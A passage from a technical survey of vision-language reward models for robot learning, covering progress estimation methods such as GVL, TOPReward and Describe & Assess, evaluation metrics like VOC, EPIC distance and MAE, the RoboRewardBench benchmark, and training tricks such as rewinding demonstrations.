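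*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses ranked lists instead of pairs to get more comparisons from each answer. A ranking of four images, for example, contains six comparisons. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences, without training a separate reward model.

*Large Reward Models* uses comparisons directly as the reward. A fine-tuned model compares the current image with an earlier one and returns +1 if the current image is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is. In simulation, this raised the success rate of an already trained policy from 55.6 to 56.6 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. With the same model before fine-tuning, the rate fell to 53.3 percent. Each comparison took about 7 seconds because the model wrote an explanation first, while a yes-or-no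 judgement of completion took about a third of a second. *RL-VLM-F* avoids most of this delay with its small reward model.

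## How does a generative model estimate progress without robot training?

The obvious way to get a progress estimate is to give a generative model the frames of a rollout in order and ask how complete the task is in each one. Ma and colleagues found that the resulting percentages tend to climb steadily from the first frame to the last, whether or not the robot does the task. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames so that the model can't simply follow the clock:

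1. The program reduces the video to 30 frames.
2. The prompt names the task and shows the first frame, with the statement that the task is 0 percent complete there.
3. The other frames follow in random order, and the prompt says that the order is random.
4. For each frame, the model writes a short description and a completion percentage.
5. The program puts the percentages back in the order of the video, which gives a progress curve.

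The model writes all the percentages in a single answer, so each one can depend on every frame and on the percentages it has already written. The team scored the results with the value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the percentages and the true order of the frames in a successful video. VOC is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for random guesses, but it does not measure whether the percentages themselves are right. On recordings from RT-1, a large robot dataset, GVL scored 0.74 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. When the model received one frame at a time, the score fell to −0.08. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) later tested 14 models and found that they all struggled to judge progress reliably from a single observation.

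### Why shuffle, and why keep the first frame?

Ma and colleagues suggest that models learn the shortcut from their training videos, whose frames are always in order. In most videos of someone doing a task, later frames show more progress, so a model can give plausible progress estimates without using the content of the frames.

When the frames were in order, successful and failed rollouts had nearly the same spread of VOC scores. Scores also stayed high for videos paired with the description of a different task. When the frames were shuffled, the correct description got the highest VOC on 9 of 13 tasks. For many wrong descriptions, the model returned a refusal instead of percentages because the frames were unrelated to the task.

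The first frame has to stay in place because many videos make just as much sense backwards. If the task is to move a cup to the other side of the table, the shuffled frames show the cup on the left, on the right and in between, but not which side it started from.

The prompt can also include examples, which are shuffled frames from another rollout with their correct percentages. The examples show the model the answer format and what a given percentage looks like, without changing its weights.

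### How well does shuffling work?

Ma and colleagues tested GVL on 20 recordings from each of 50 datasets in the Open X-Embodiment collection. Where a dataset had no written instructions, they used the last frame of the recording as the goal. Most VOC scores were clearly positive. LIV, which had learned distances from kitchen videos, was no better than random when the goal was a sentence. It came close to GVL when the goal was a picture, but that test is easier for LIV because almost any measure of image similarity rises as the frames approach the final one.

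The team also recorded 250 tasks on two-armed robots, including folding a dress into eighths and removing three gears one after another. On these tasks, GVL's median VOC was only 0.12, and a little over 60 percent of the scores were positive. Adding one example of the same task to the prompt raised the median to 0.37 and the share of positive scores to 90 percent. On 13 tasks with many recordings, accuracy kept improving up to five examples, or 150 images. A video of a person doing the task by hand also helped, as did an example of a different task, though less than one of the same task. Someone has to supply these examples, so the better results are not zero-shot in the sense of needing only a sentence.

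### Filtering data

A low VOC can result from model error or from a poor recording. Ma and colleagues used VOC to rank robot datasets. RT-1, which people recorded by remote control with a fairly fixed camera, ranked near the top. DROID, a large collection of household tasks, averaged −0.01. In its low-scoring recordings, the camera often missed the robot's movement or the arm hid objects. RoboNet, in which robots mostly moved at random, averaged −0.85.

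RoboNet's average score of −0.85 probably reflects unusable answers from Gemini as well as the dataset's quality. Refusals and badly formatted answers appear as −1 in these results, while random guessing would average about 0, so most of the answers were probably unusable. With GPT-4o in place of Gemini, RoboNet averaged 0.24.

*OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to robot recordings that people had shared online. In one dataset of 150 episodes, one episode's progress curve was unlike all the others, which suggested a faulty example. In another dataset, the instruction was to dig up grass and dump it in a truck. The progress estimates often fell where they should have risen, and the team blamed the instruction, which doesn't say how much to dig.

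VOC can also be used to detect success, on the theory that the frames of a failed attempt are harder to order because the robot repeats itself or moves erratically. Ma and colleagues tested this on six simulated two-armed tasks, counting a rollout as successful if its VOC was above 0.5. This method was correct 71 percent of the time, or 75 percent with one example in the prompt. When asked directly whether the robot had succeeded, the same model was correct 62 percent of the time. Policies trained to imitate only the rollouts GVL classified as successful did better than policies trained to imitate all of them. But a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong result could still get a high VOC.

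### Weighting demonstrations

Progress estimates can also show which parts of a demonstration are worth copying. Ma and colleagues trained policies on human demonstrations and gave the action at step k the weight

w = exp(τ(vₖ₊₁ − vₖ))

where v is the estimated progress and τ sets how strongly the weights react to it. An action that precedes a jump in progress counts for more than one that precedes a pause. The table gives the results on seven real two-armed tasks, as points out of 10 attempts, sorted by GVL's VOC on the demonstrations. The prompt contained one example.

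| Task | VOC | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 7 | 5 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 7 | 6 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 4.67 | 7 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 4 | 6 |

Over all seven tasks the gain is small, from 37.5 to 40.2 points. The weights hurt performance only on the two tasks with the lowest VOC, where the overhead camera didn't show enough detail to follow the task. With ten attempts per task, the result for any one task could be due to chance, but it still seems sensible to check the VOC on a few demonstrations before using the weights.

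### Open models fall behind

GVL's first results came from commercial models. Budzianowski and colleagues repeated the test on 50 episodes from each of four datasets, using three commercial models and ten open ones, whose weights anyone can download. They also confirmed that the newer commercial models still relied too much on frame order when the frames weren't shuffled.

On a door-opening dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a VOC of 0.92 without examples, and the best open model reached 0.64. The team reports that open models reach about 60 to 70 percent of the commercial models' scores, but the gap was wider on the hardest of the four datasets, where the best open model scored 0.10 and GPT-4o scored 0.53. The two smallest open models scored close to zero on all four datasets.

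The team also recorded an electronics assembly task that requires sub-millimetre precision, once with a person and once with two robot arms, and kept the recordings private so that no model could train on them. The models did no better than chance without examples, and most scores were still only between 0.1 and 0.3 when they were given two.

### Using the probability of "True"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, offer an explanation for this gap. GVL requires a model to write dozens of numbers in a fixed format, and they suspect that open models understand the videos but are bad at writing the numbers. Their method therefore never asks for a number. It gives the model the video up to frame t, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that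 the next token is "True":

rₜ = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

A probability of 0.37 gives a reward of about −1, and a probability of 0.0025 gives about −6. To get a curve, the program repeats the question for longer and longer stretches of the video, all starting at the first frame. Each stretch needs its own pass through the model, but the model does not generate an answer.

Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed more between successful and failed rollouts than that of any other token. They also tried the probability of the whole instruction, which worked less well. They suspect this is because, when the task is to peel an apple, the model assigns a high probability to the word "apple" whenever an apple is in view, peeled or not.

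The logarithm has no lower limit, so for graphs and VOC scores the team rescales each episode to run from 0 to 1:

sₜ = (rₜ − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r)

The program can't do this while the robot is still acting, because it doesn't yet have the highest and lowest values. Doing this also discards information, as these two invented rollouts show.

| Share of video shown | Success: r | Success: s | Failure: r | Failure: s |
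|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −6.0 | 0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 50% | −4.0 | 0.4 | −5.8 | 0.4 |
| 75% | −2.0 | 0.8 | −5.6 | 0.8 |
| 100% | −1.0 | 1 | −5.5 | 1 |

Halfway through the successful rollout, −4.0 is the highest value so far, so a program that rescaled as it went would give it a 1 instead of 0.4. Rescaling also makes the two rollouts' scores identical, even though the model gave "True" a probability of 37 percent at the end of one and 0.4 percent at the end of the other. Chen and colleagues therefore use the rescaled scores only to study the order within an episode, and the raw scores to compare episodes.

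### Results on the same models

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 33 Open X-Embodiment datasets, with 20 episodes from each. Average VOC scores were:

| Model | GVL | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B (open) | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (commercial) | 0.572 | 0.430 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.942 with TOPReward and 0.316 with GVL on 113 further tasks that the team recorded with four kinds of robot. With Gemini, GVL scored higher than TOPReward. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because Google's interface wraps every prompt in a chat format, which also lowered the open models' scores. TOPReward can't be used with some commercial models. Memmel and colleagues could not use it with Gemini 3 because users don't have access to the token probabilities.

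For real-robot tests, Chen and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks on a small one-armed robot and fine-tuned a pretrained policy on them. As in GVL's experiment, the weights came from the change in score:

w = min(exp(0.2(rₜ − rₜ₋₁)), 2)

An action reaches the maximum weight of 2 when the probability of "True" rises 32-fold over the step. The table gives points out of 10 attempts, with partial credit for completed subtasks.

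| Task | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Place a toy car in a box | 3 | 2 |
| Stack a red cube on a green one | 2.33 | 1 |
| Put a pen into a cup | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| Place a doll in a box | 10 | 7 |
| Pick up a cube | 10 | 7 |
| Put a cube in a cup | 9 | 6 |

Some of these gains are small, but if the weights made no difference, they would appear to help on all six tasks only about one time in 64. The result doesn't hold for every way of scoring with an open model. *Large Reward Models* weighted demonstrations by progress scores from an unmodified Qwen3-VL and tested each policy 60 times on four real tasks. Success at taking a tissue out of a box rose from 8.3 to 95.0 percent, but success at opening a drawer fell from 46.7 to 18.3 percent. Of the remaining two tasks, success rose on one and fell on the other.

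### Do open models understand more than they can write?

The results for Molmo2-8B support Chen and colleagues' explanation. With GVL, its average VOC was exactly zero on most of the 33 datasets. A model that ordered the frames badly would score a little above or below zero, so Molmo2 was probably giving every frame the same number or producing no usable output. Reading a probability avoids this problem.

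GVL also shuffles the frames, while TOPReward leaves them in order and shows a longer video each time. TOPReward therefore brings back the cue that GVL was designed to remove. A score that simply grew with the length of the video would have a perfect VOC.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by playing expert demonstrations backwards on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and Meta-World. In the "backwards" columns, a positive number means the score correctly fell as the robot undid the task, and a negative number means it rose.

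| Method and model | LIBERO, forwards | LIBERO, backwards | Meta-World, forwards | Meta-World, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.76 | −0.34 | 0.62 | −0.67 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| GVL, GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

TOPReward's score tended to rise whether the video played forwards or backwards, so the passage of time must account for much of its high VOC. GVL with a strong model passed the test in both directions, but did less well on backwards videos.

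The level of the raw score depends on the task as well as on time. On 150 successful episodes, Chen and colleagues found that the score averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, an almost 29-fold difference in probability, even though the videos were the same length in both cases. The score's rise within a video, however, is a much less reliable sign of progress.

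Evidence is mixed on whether the level of the score separates success from failure. Chen and colleagues tested 279 of their own episodes and found that a success scored higher than a failure about 94 percent of the time with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 73 percent for GVL. The 94 percent result came from a score that combined the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" with a separate yes-or-no question about the full video. Liang and colleagues tested the plain "True" score on newly recorded rollouts that were not in the training data of any reward model they tested. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful rollouts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. TOPReward got 0.13, and GVL with GPT-5 mini got 0.19.

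Difficulty writing numbers therefore seems to explain part of the gap between open and commercial models, and probably most of the gap for Molmo2. The jump from 0.218 to 0.874 overstates how much Qwen3-VL already understood. A cleaner test would use the same frames in the same order and change only whether the model writes a number or the program reads a probability.

### Describing the video before scoring it

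Memmel and colleagues trace the trouble to the instruction itself. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each step. The model didn't object. It wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next, which rewards any movement at all. Their method, D&A (Describe & Assess), keeps the instruction away from the part of the process that describes the video:

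1. The model receives the instruction and the video, and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. In a fresh conversation, it receives the video and the list without the instruction, and describes what happens in each frame. The prompt tells it not to guess what the robot is trying to do.
3. In another fresh conversation, it receives the instruction and the descriptions without the video. It writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then gives each frame a percentage.

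In one video, a robot had to measure out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans and stopped at 14.8. The description included the reading on the scale, and the final score was 92 percent.

The list of objects is essential. In a test with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a plain prompt got 0.486 and the full method got 0.626 on the same kind of ranking score that Liang and colleagues used. Without the list, the method got only 0.457, because the descriptions often left out the objects that mattered.

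Memmel and colleagues also recorded 54 new rollouts, half of them failures, across 14 tasks. D&A scored 0.67 at ranking these, compared with 0.44 for a plain prompt with the frames in order, 0.27 for GVL and 0.24 for TOPReward. TOPReward ran on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the others used Gemini 3 Flash. The plain prompt's lead over GVL is surprising, given how poorly prompts with ordered frames worked in 2024. Newer models may be better at noticing failure in an ordered video, and GVL's shuffling makes it harder to follow what the robot did. The plain prompt still overrated many failures, even though it had the highest VOC, at 0.96.

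The team then used the scores for reinforcement learning on a real robot, with the instruction "put the fruit in the bowl". The starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of a banana and succeeded 10 percent of the time. With D&A's rewards, it reached 100 percent in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, which gave high rewards for both objects, it ended at 5 percent. This is only one task, but it is a much harder test of the rewards than weighted imitation, because the model has to score whatever mistakes the policy makes.

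D&A takes about 25 seconds and 4 cents per rollout with recent Gemini models. Like GVL, it needs the finished video, so the rewards arrive only after the rollout ends, whereas TOPReward's raw score is available while the robot is still moving. D&A's score also can't be more precise than the descriptions. If two gripper positions differ by a few millimetres and the text describes both as "close to the key", they get the same reward.

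## How do researchers test whether a reward tracks true progress?

The most direct test of a reward is to train a policy with it and measure how often the policy succeeds. This is slow on a real robot, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on exploration, the policy's architecture, how the scene is reset and the physics of the environment, so a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measured progress correctly. Most tests are therefore offline. The reward model scores a fixed set of images or videos, and researchers compare the scores with some standard.

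### EPIC distance

If researchers know the true reward in every state, they can compare it directly with the model's reward. Simply subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two rewards can differ in scale, or by a shaping bonus, and still have the same best policies. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in 2021 to ignore such differences, and Rocamonde and colleagues used it to test CLIP:

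D = (1/√2) √(1 − ρ(C(R₁), C(R₂)))

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and C puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, a, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lowercase letters stand for a state, an action and the next state. The capital letters stand for random states and actions drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses, and E denotes the average over them. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping bonus, and the correlation does not depend on the rewards' scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

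For a task that consists of reaching a goal, the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. Both this reward and CLIP's depend only on the state the agent reaches, so the terms with γ cancel and C(R) is just R(s′) minus its average. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, which leaves

D = (1/√2) √(1 − ρ), with ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (m₁ − m₀) / σ

where p is the share of goal states in the test set, m₁ and m₀ are CLIP's average scores for goal states and other states, and σ is the standard deviation of all its scores. In this case, the EPIC distance measures how well CLIP separates pictures of the goal from other pictures.

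Suppose half the test images show a kneeling humanoid, the average scores are 0.26 for kneeling and 0.24 for everything else, and σ is 0.02. Then ρ and the EPIC distance are both 0.5. If only 5 percent of the images show kneeling and the scores within each group are spread as before, ρ drops to 0.24 and the distance rises to 0.61, although CLIP hasn't changed. EPIC distances can therefore be compared only on the same test set.

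The test also depends on where the images come from. For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues took them from saved copies of the policy in their most successful training run, and one of the team labelled each image as kneeling or not. The images show only what that agent did. An agent trained with a different reward model might find other poses with undeservedly high scores, which the test would miss.

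### Value-order correlation

The value-order correlation (VOC) needs no labels beyond the knowledge that a video shows a success. Chen and colleagues write it as

VOC = rank-correlation(argsort(s₁, …, s_K), (t₁, …, t_K))

where s₁ to s_K are the model's scores for K frames and t₁ to t_K are the times of those frames. If no two scores are equal, this comes to

VOC = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its place in the video.

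A "model" that only counts frames, ignoring the images and the instruction, shows the weakness of VOC. In this invented example, a robot opens the middle drawer, lets it slide back a little and then opens it fully.

| Frame | True progress | Frame counter, "open the middle drawer" | Frame counter, "peel the apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
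| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The frame counter ranks the frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so every d is 0 and its VOC is 1, the maximum, for both instructions. A model that tracked the true progress would rank them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Two of the differences would then be 1, so its VOC would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The accurate model therefore scores lower than the frame counter, which doesn't measure progress.

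Papers also calculate VOC in different ways. Chen and colleagues use the rank correlation between the scores and time, while Liang and colleagues use the Pearson correlation, which is lower when progress is uneven. If the scores for five frames are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1, the rank version gives 1 and the Pearson version gives 0.72. VOC figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

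The best models now get almost perfect VOC scores, so the measure hardly separates them. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, tested their own reward model and several general-purpose models on Liang and colleagues' newly recorded videos. Every model listed in their main results had a VOC of at least 0.97. The models differed much more on the Kendall rank correlation, which measures whether better rollouts get higher final scores:

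τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

On this measure, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI scored 0.82 and the open model Qwen3.5 scored 0.49. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern in three versions of Robometer that differed in how much they learned about failure in training. VOC barely changed (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94), while the Kendall correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.54 to 0.64. Ranking whole rollouts requires examples of failure, which VOC excludes by design.

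### Changing the instruction

Researchers can check whether a score depends on the instruction by scoring each video with its own instruction and with those for all the other tasks. The results form a matrix with a row for each video and a column for each instruction, with the correct pairs on the diagonal. A model that uses the instruction gives high scores on the diagonal and low ones elsewhere. A frame counter gives every finished video the same score whatever the instruction, so its matrix is uniform.

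Chen and colleagues did this with 20 tasks, using the score at the end of each video. They turned the scores into positive weights and rescaled the matrix until every row and every column added up to 1. A model that ignores the instruction would have an average weight of 1/20, or 0.05, on the diagonal. The average was 0.420 for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.149 for Robometer.

Liang and colleagues published a similar matrix for unseen tasks they had recorded themselves, and Robometer had the clearest diagonal of the models shown. Each team's model thus came first in that team's own test. The teams used different videos and normalised the scores differently, with Liang and colleagues rescaling only the columns. TOPReward's scores are logarithms with no lower limit, whereas Robometer's lie between 0 and 1, so turning both into weights may exaggerate the differences between TOPReward's scores.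 The matrices are good evidence that both models use the instruction, but they don't reliably show which uses it better.

A model can also produce a clear diagonal with a fairly shallow understanding. If one video shows a towel and another a banana, it can match each video to its instruction just by recognising the object named. These matrices include only successful rollouts, so they don't test whether a model would reward a robot that reached for the right object and dropped it.

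### RoboRewardBench

VOC and the matrices compare a model's scores with each other. RoboRewardBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, compares each score with a human-verified grade. It contains 2,831 rollouts from 14 types of robot. The model receives the whole video and grades the final state from 1 to 5. A 2 means a small, insufficient change towards the goal. A 3 means good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements violated, and a 4 means that only one minor requirement is missing.

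The team chose five progress levels after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with learned progress scores, either continuous or in five levels, improved nearly as fast as those trained with the simulator's own reward. Policies trained with a learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse. The team preferred five levels to a continuous scale because people can label them more consistently.

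About a third of the rollouts come from RoboArena, where people test robot policies and score the results, so the failures among them are real. The rest come from successful demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment. The team made lower-graded examples from these by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. A person then checked every example, and the team discarded any whose grade the video didn't justify.

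The main measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the model's grade r̂ and the verified grade r:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2. The table shows some of the 22 models in the original ranking.

| Rank | Model | Overall MAE | MAE on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
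| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall score averages the source datasets with equal weight, regardless of their size. RoboArena supplies over a third of the rollouts but, judging from the published averages, counts for less than 5 percent of the overall score. The models rank differently on RoboArena alone, where Qwen3-VL 8B, which had no reward training, scores slightly better than GPT-5 mini. The RoboArena column probably deserves more weight when the goal is to reward a robot's own attempts. RoboReward's lead is also partly due to its training on examples from the same collections, although the task descriptions in the test set were new to it.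 The averages also hide large differences between robots and camera views.

Newer models have overtaken RoboReward. Leng and colleagues report an MAE of 0.400 for Flora-Rewarder, a model they fine-tuned on robot data, and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the other general-purpose models they tested had higher errors than GPT-5 mini's 0.691, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.780, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.833 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.882. Kimi K3, an open model, got 0.682. Memmel and colleagues report 0.63 both for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and for their own describe-then-score method with GPT-6 Astra.

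Small differences in these figures mean little, because the teams use different prompts and numbers of frames. *Robo2Process* (2026) tested the RoboReward models on RoboArena before training them further, and reported errors of 0.996 for the 8B model and 1.089 for the 4B model, well above the 0.768 and 0.806 that Lee and colleagues had published. The gap for the 8B model is as large as the difference between first and seventh place in the overall ranking.

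Public test videos can also end up in a model's training data. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Gemini 4 Argon was trained on the videos from Liang and colleagues. They suspect this because their method barely improved Argon's results on those videos but improved them considerably on new videos they recorded themselves.

MAE can mislead too, because it treats all errors of the same size alike. Suppose a test has five successes, graded 5, and five near misses, graded 4. A model that gives all ten a 5 has an MAE of 0.5. A model that gives the successes a 4 and the near misses a 3 has an MAE of 1.0, but only the second model's scores could train a policy to prefer success. MAE also penalises scores on an unusual scale. In Memmel and colleagues' test, TOPReward had an MAE of 1.80, even though its scores contain some information about success. Always answering 3 would give a lower MAE if the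 grades were evenly spread.

### Errors and recovery

A grade for the final state can't show whether a model noticed a mistake along the way. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset to test this. It contains 3,156 recordings of a two-armed robot, totaling about 15.7 hours. In one task, the robot turns over parcels and pushes them away. In the other, it picks up medicine bottles, scans them and puts them in a basket. Each recording has labels for the stages of the task and for the frames in which something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The robot makes mistakes in 263 recordings and recovers in all of them.

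From these labels, the team computes a target that can fall and rise again:

1. Each stage covers a fixed range of progress, and without errors the target rises through it at a steady rate.
2. During an error, the target falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero.
3. After the error, it rises at a new rate that brings it to the correct value at the end of the stage.

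Suppose a stage lasts 100 frames and covers progress from 0.25 to 0.50, so the target rises by 0.0025 per frame. The robot drops the bottle at frame 40, when the target is 0.35, and needs 20 frames to get it back. The target falls to 0.30 and then rises by 0.005 per frame over the last 40 frames.

By convention, the size of the drop in the target depends on how long the error lasts, regardless of whether the bottle slipped slightly or fell all the way back into the bin. The target still moves in the right direction, so the team can correct VOC's main fault by comparing the ranking of the model's scores with the ranking of the targets instead of with time.

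Wang and colleagues compared their progress model, REMORA, with an earlier model, SARM, after training both on the same targets. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, REMORA's average error was 0.033 and SARM's was 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1. SARM had the better rank correlation, 0.978 against 0.959. REMORA normally uses its previous estimate to choose between possible values in each frame's prediction. Without this step, its average error rose to 0.060.

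These results show that a model can follow setbacks in a task it has trained on, but not how well a zero-shot reward model would do. Errors take up only about 3 percent of the labelled bottle footage, so a model could miss most of them and still have a low average prediction error. Every recording ends in success, so researchers can't use the dataset to test whether a model rewards a final failure.

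Leng and colleagues tested general-purpose models on mistakes more directly. People labelled each half-second of 40 rollouts by two-armed robots as normal, suboptimal or a failure. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best Kendall correlation and a nearly perfect VOC, detected none of the failure steps. Flora-Rewarder detected 53 percent of them but also labelled about 11 percent of the normal steps as failures. Unlike the general-purpose models, Flora-Rewarder had labels of this kind in its training data.

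Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, constructed pairs of cases that differ in the thing being tested. Their benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots and covers four situations:

- The robot moves as if doing the task, but the movement has no effect.
- It puts the object in the wrong place or breaks another condition of the task.
- It achieves the goal and then loses it again.
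- The camera view doesn't show what is needed to judge the result.

Across 27 reward models and other evaluators, the best final scores were good enough to choose between complete rollouts or filter a dataset. Scores during a rollout tracked the movement more closely than the state of the task, and none of the models indicated when the view needed to judge the task was missing. RoboReward filtered finished rollouts well but was the worst at detecting lost progress.

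### Does offline accuracy predict training results?

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They measured a model's mean absolute error (MAE) on held-out rollouts before reward training and at several stages of it, then used each version to train policies on three robot-arm tasks. The correlation between reward accuracy and the policies' final performance was 0.83.

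In the team's experiments on a real robot, the reward model with the lower mean absolute error also produced the better policy. With rewards from that model, RoboReward 8B, the policy's success rate rose from 5 to 50 percent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 percent at opening a drawer. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, it reached only 10 and 45 percent. With human rewards, it reached 75 and 90 percent. This adds only a little support, because the rankings of two reward models would agree by chance half the time.

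Policy success may not improve smoothly with offline measures of reward quality. Rocamonde and colleagues found that the EPIC distance improved gradually as CLIP models got larger, but success at kneeling appeared suddenly with the largest model. Liang and colleagues trained policies on two simulated tasks with different versions of Robometer and found that policies learned fastest with the version that had the best offline results.

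*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can have a low average error on a dataset and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true return falls far short of the best possible. For example, a bad policy might visit only situations that make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model could give the maximum reward in those situations and be exactly right everywhere else. If the largest possible error is 1, the model's average error is below ε, yet it gives the bad policy the highest possible score.

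Such a fault might barely affect a model's score on a test like RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 rollouts. For example, a robot might hold its gripper in front of a shut drawer so that the drawer looks open. If three of the rollouts showed this, a model that graded all three as 5 instead of 1 would add only 12/2,831, or about 0.004, to its MAE averaged over rollouts. But the same fault could change what a policy learns. If a policy that tries to open the drawer succeeds 90 percent of the time, getting a 5 for each success and a 1 for each failure, its average grade is 4.6. Blocking the view always gets a 5, so a learning algorithm that finds both will prefer it, even though it never opens the drawer.

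The theorem and the correlation of 0.83 are compatible, because the theorem shows only that bad cases exist, while the correlation describes the reward models that Lee and colleagues actually trained. Their policies had already learned from demonstrations, and the learning algorithm refined what they could do instead of searching from scratch, so the policies probably stayed close to the kind of behaviour in the test rollouts. The reward models also ranged from untrained to fully trained, so they must have differed greatly in common errors, which affect both the test score and the policy. Among models that have already eliminated the common errors, rare errors matter more, and the correlation could be much weaker.

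Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the data covers every possible situation, a low enough error guarantees low regret. The error may need to be extremely low when an important situation is rare, and no single threshold is low enough for all datasets.

The accuracy a reward model needs depends on its use. Choosing the best of ten finished rollouts requires only ranking those ten correctly, whereas reinforcement learning gives the policy thousands of chances to find a mistake in the reward model. Retesting the reward model on rollouts from the policy in training would catch some mistakes that a fixed benchmark misses, but someone has to label new rollouts whenever the policy's behaviour changes.

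## What does training on robot data add?

Engineers collect robot datasets mainly to train policies by imitation, which makes the datasets poorly suited to training reward models. The Open X-Embodiment collection holds about a million recordings, nearly all of people steering a robot to success. A reward model trained on these recordings unmodified can do well without assessing the robot's performance. If it is trained to grade the end of each video, it can answer "complete" every time. If it is trained to estimate progress from the order of the frames, it can raise its estimate steadily regardless of what the frames show. Most early rollouts in reinforcement learning fail, and this training does not teach the model to give them low scores.

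Failed attempts are harder to label than successful demonstrations, where one can assume that progress climbs from 0 to 1. Someone has to judge how far the robot had got at each moment of a failed attempt, and people may reasonably disagree. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to create failure examples from successful demonstrations, or to learn from failures without scoring their progress.

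### Playing demonstrations backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of failure by rewinding videos. For example, in a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, the gripper might have the cup by frame 6. Rewinding three frames from there gives a video of frames 1 to 6 followed by frames 5, 4 and 3, in which the robot seems to grasp the cup and then lose it. The progress labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

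For ordinary videos the training loss is

L = Σ (R(v₁:ₜ, l) − t/T)² + Σ R(v′₁:ₜ, l)²

where R is the model's score, v₁:ₜ is the video up to frame t of T, l is its instruction and v′ is a video of some other task. The second sum pushes the score towards 0 when the video and the instruction don't belong together. Rewound videos add the same kind of squared error, with the falling labels as targets.

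ReWiND's model processes the whole video up to the current frame. In a normal demonstration, a longer video always means more progress, so the model could learn to judge progress by length alone. Rewound videos break this link because progress falls during the rewound part while the video keeps getting longer. For the same reason, ReWiND tells the model which frame came first but not the positions of the others. Rewinding would teach nothing to a model that scores one frame at a time, because each frame has the same progress label in both directions.

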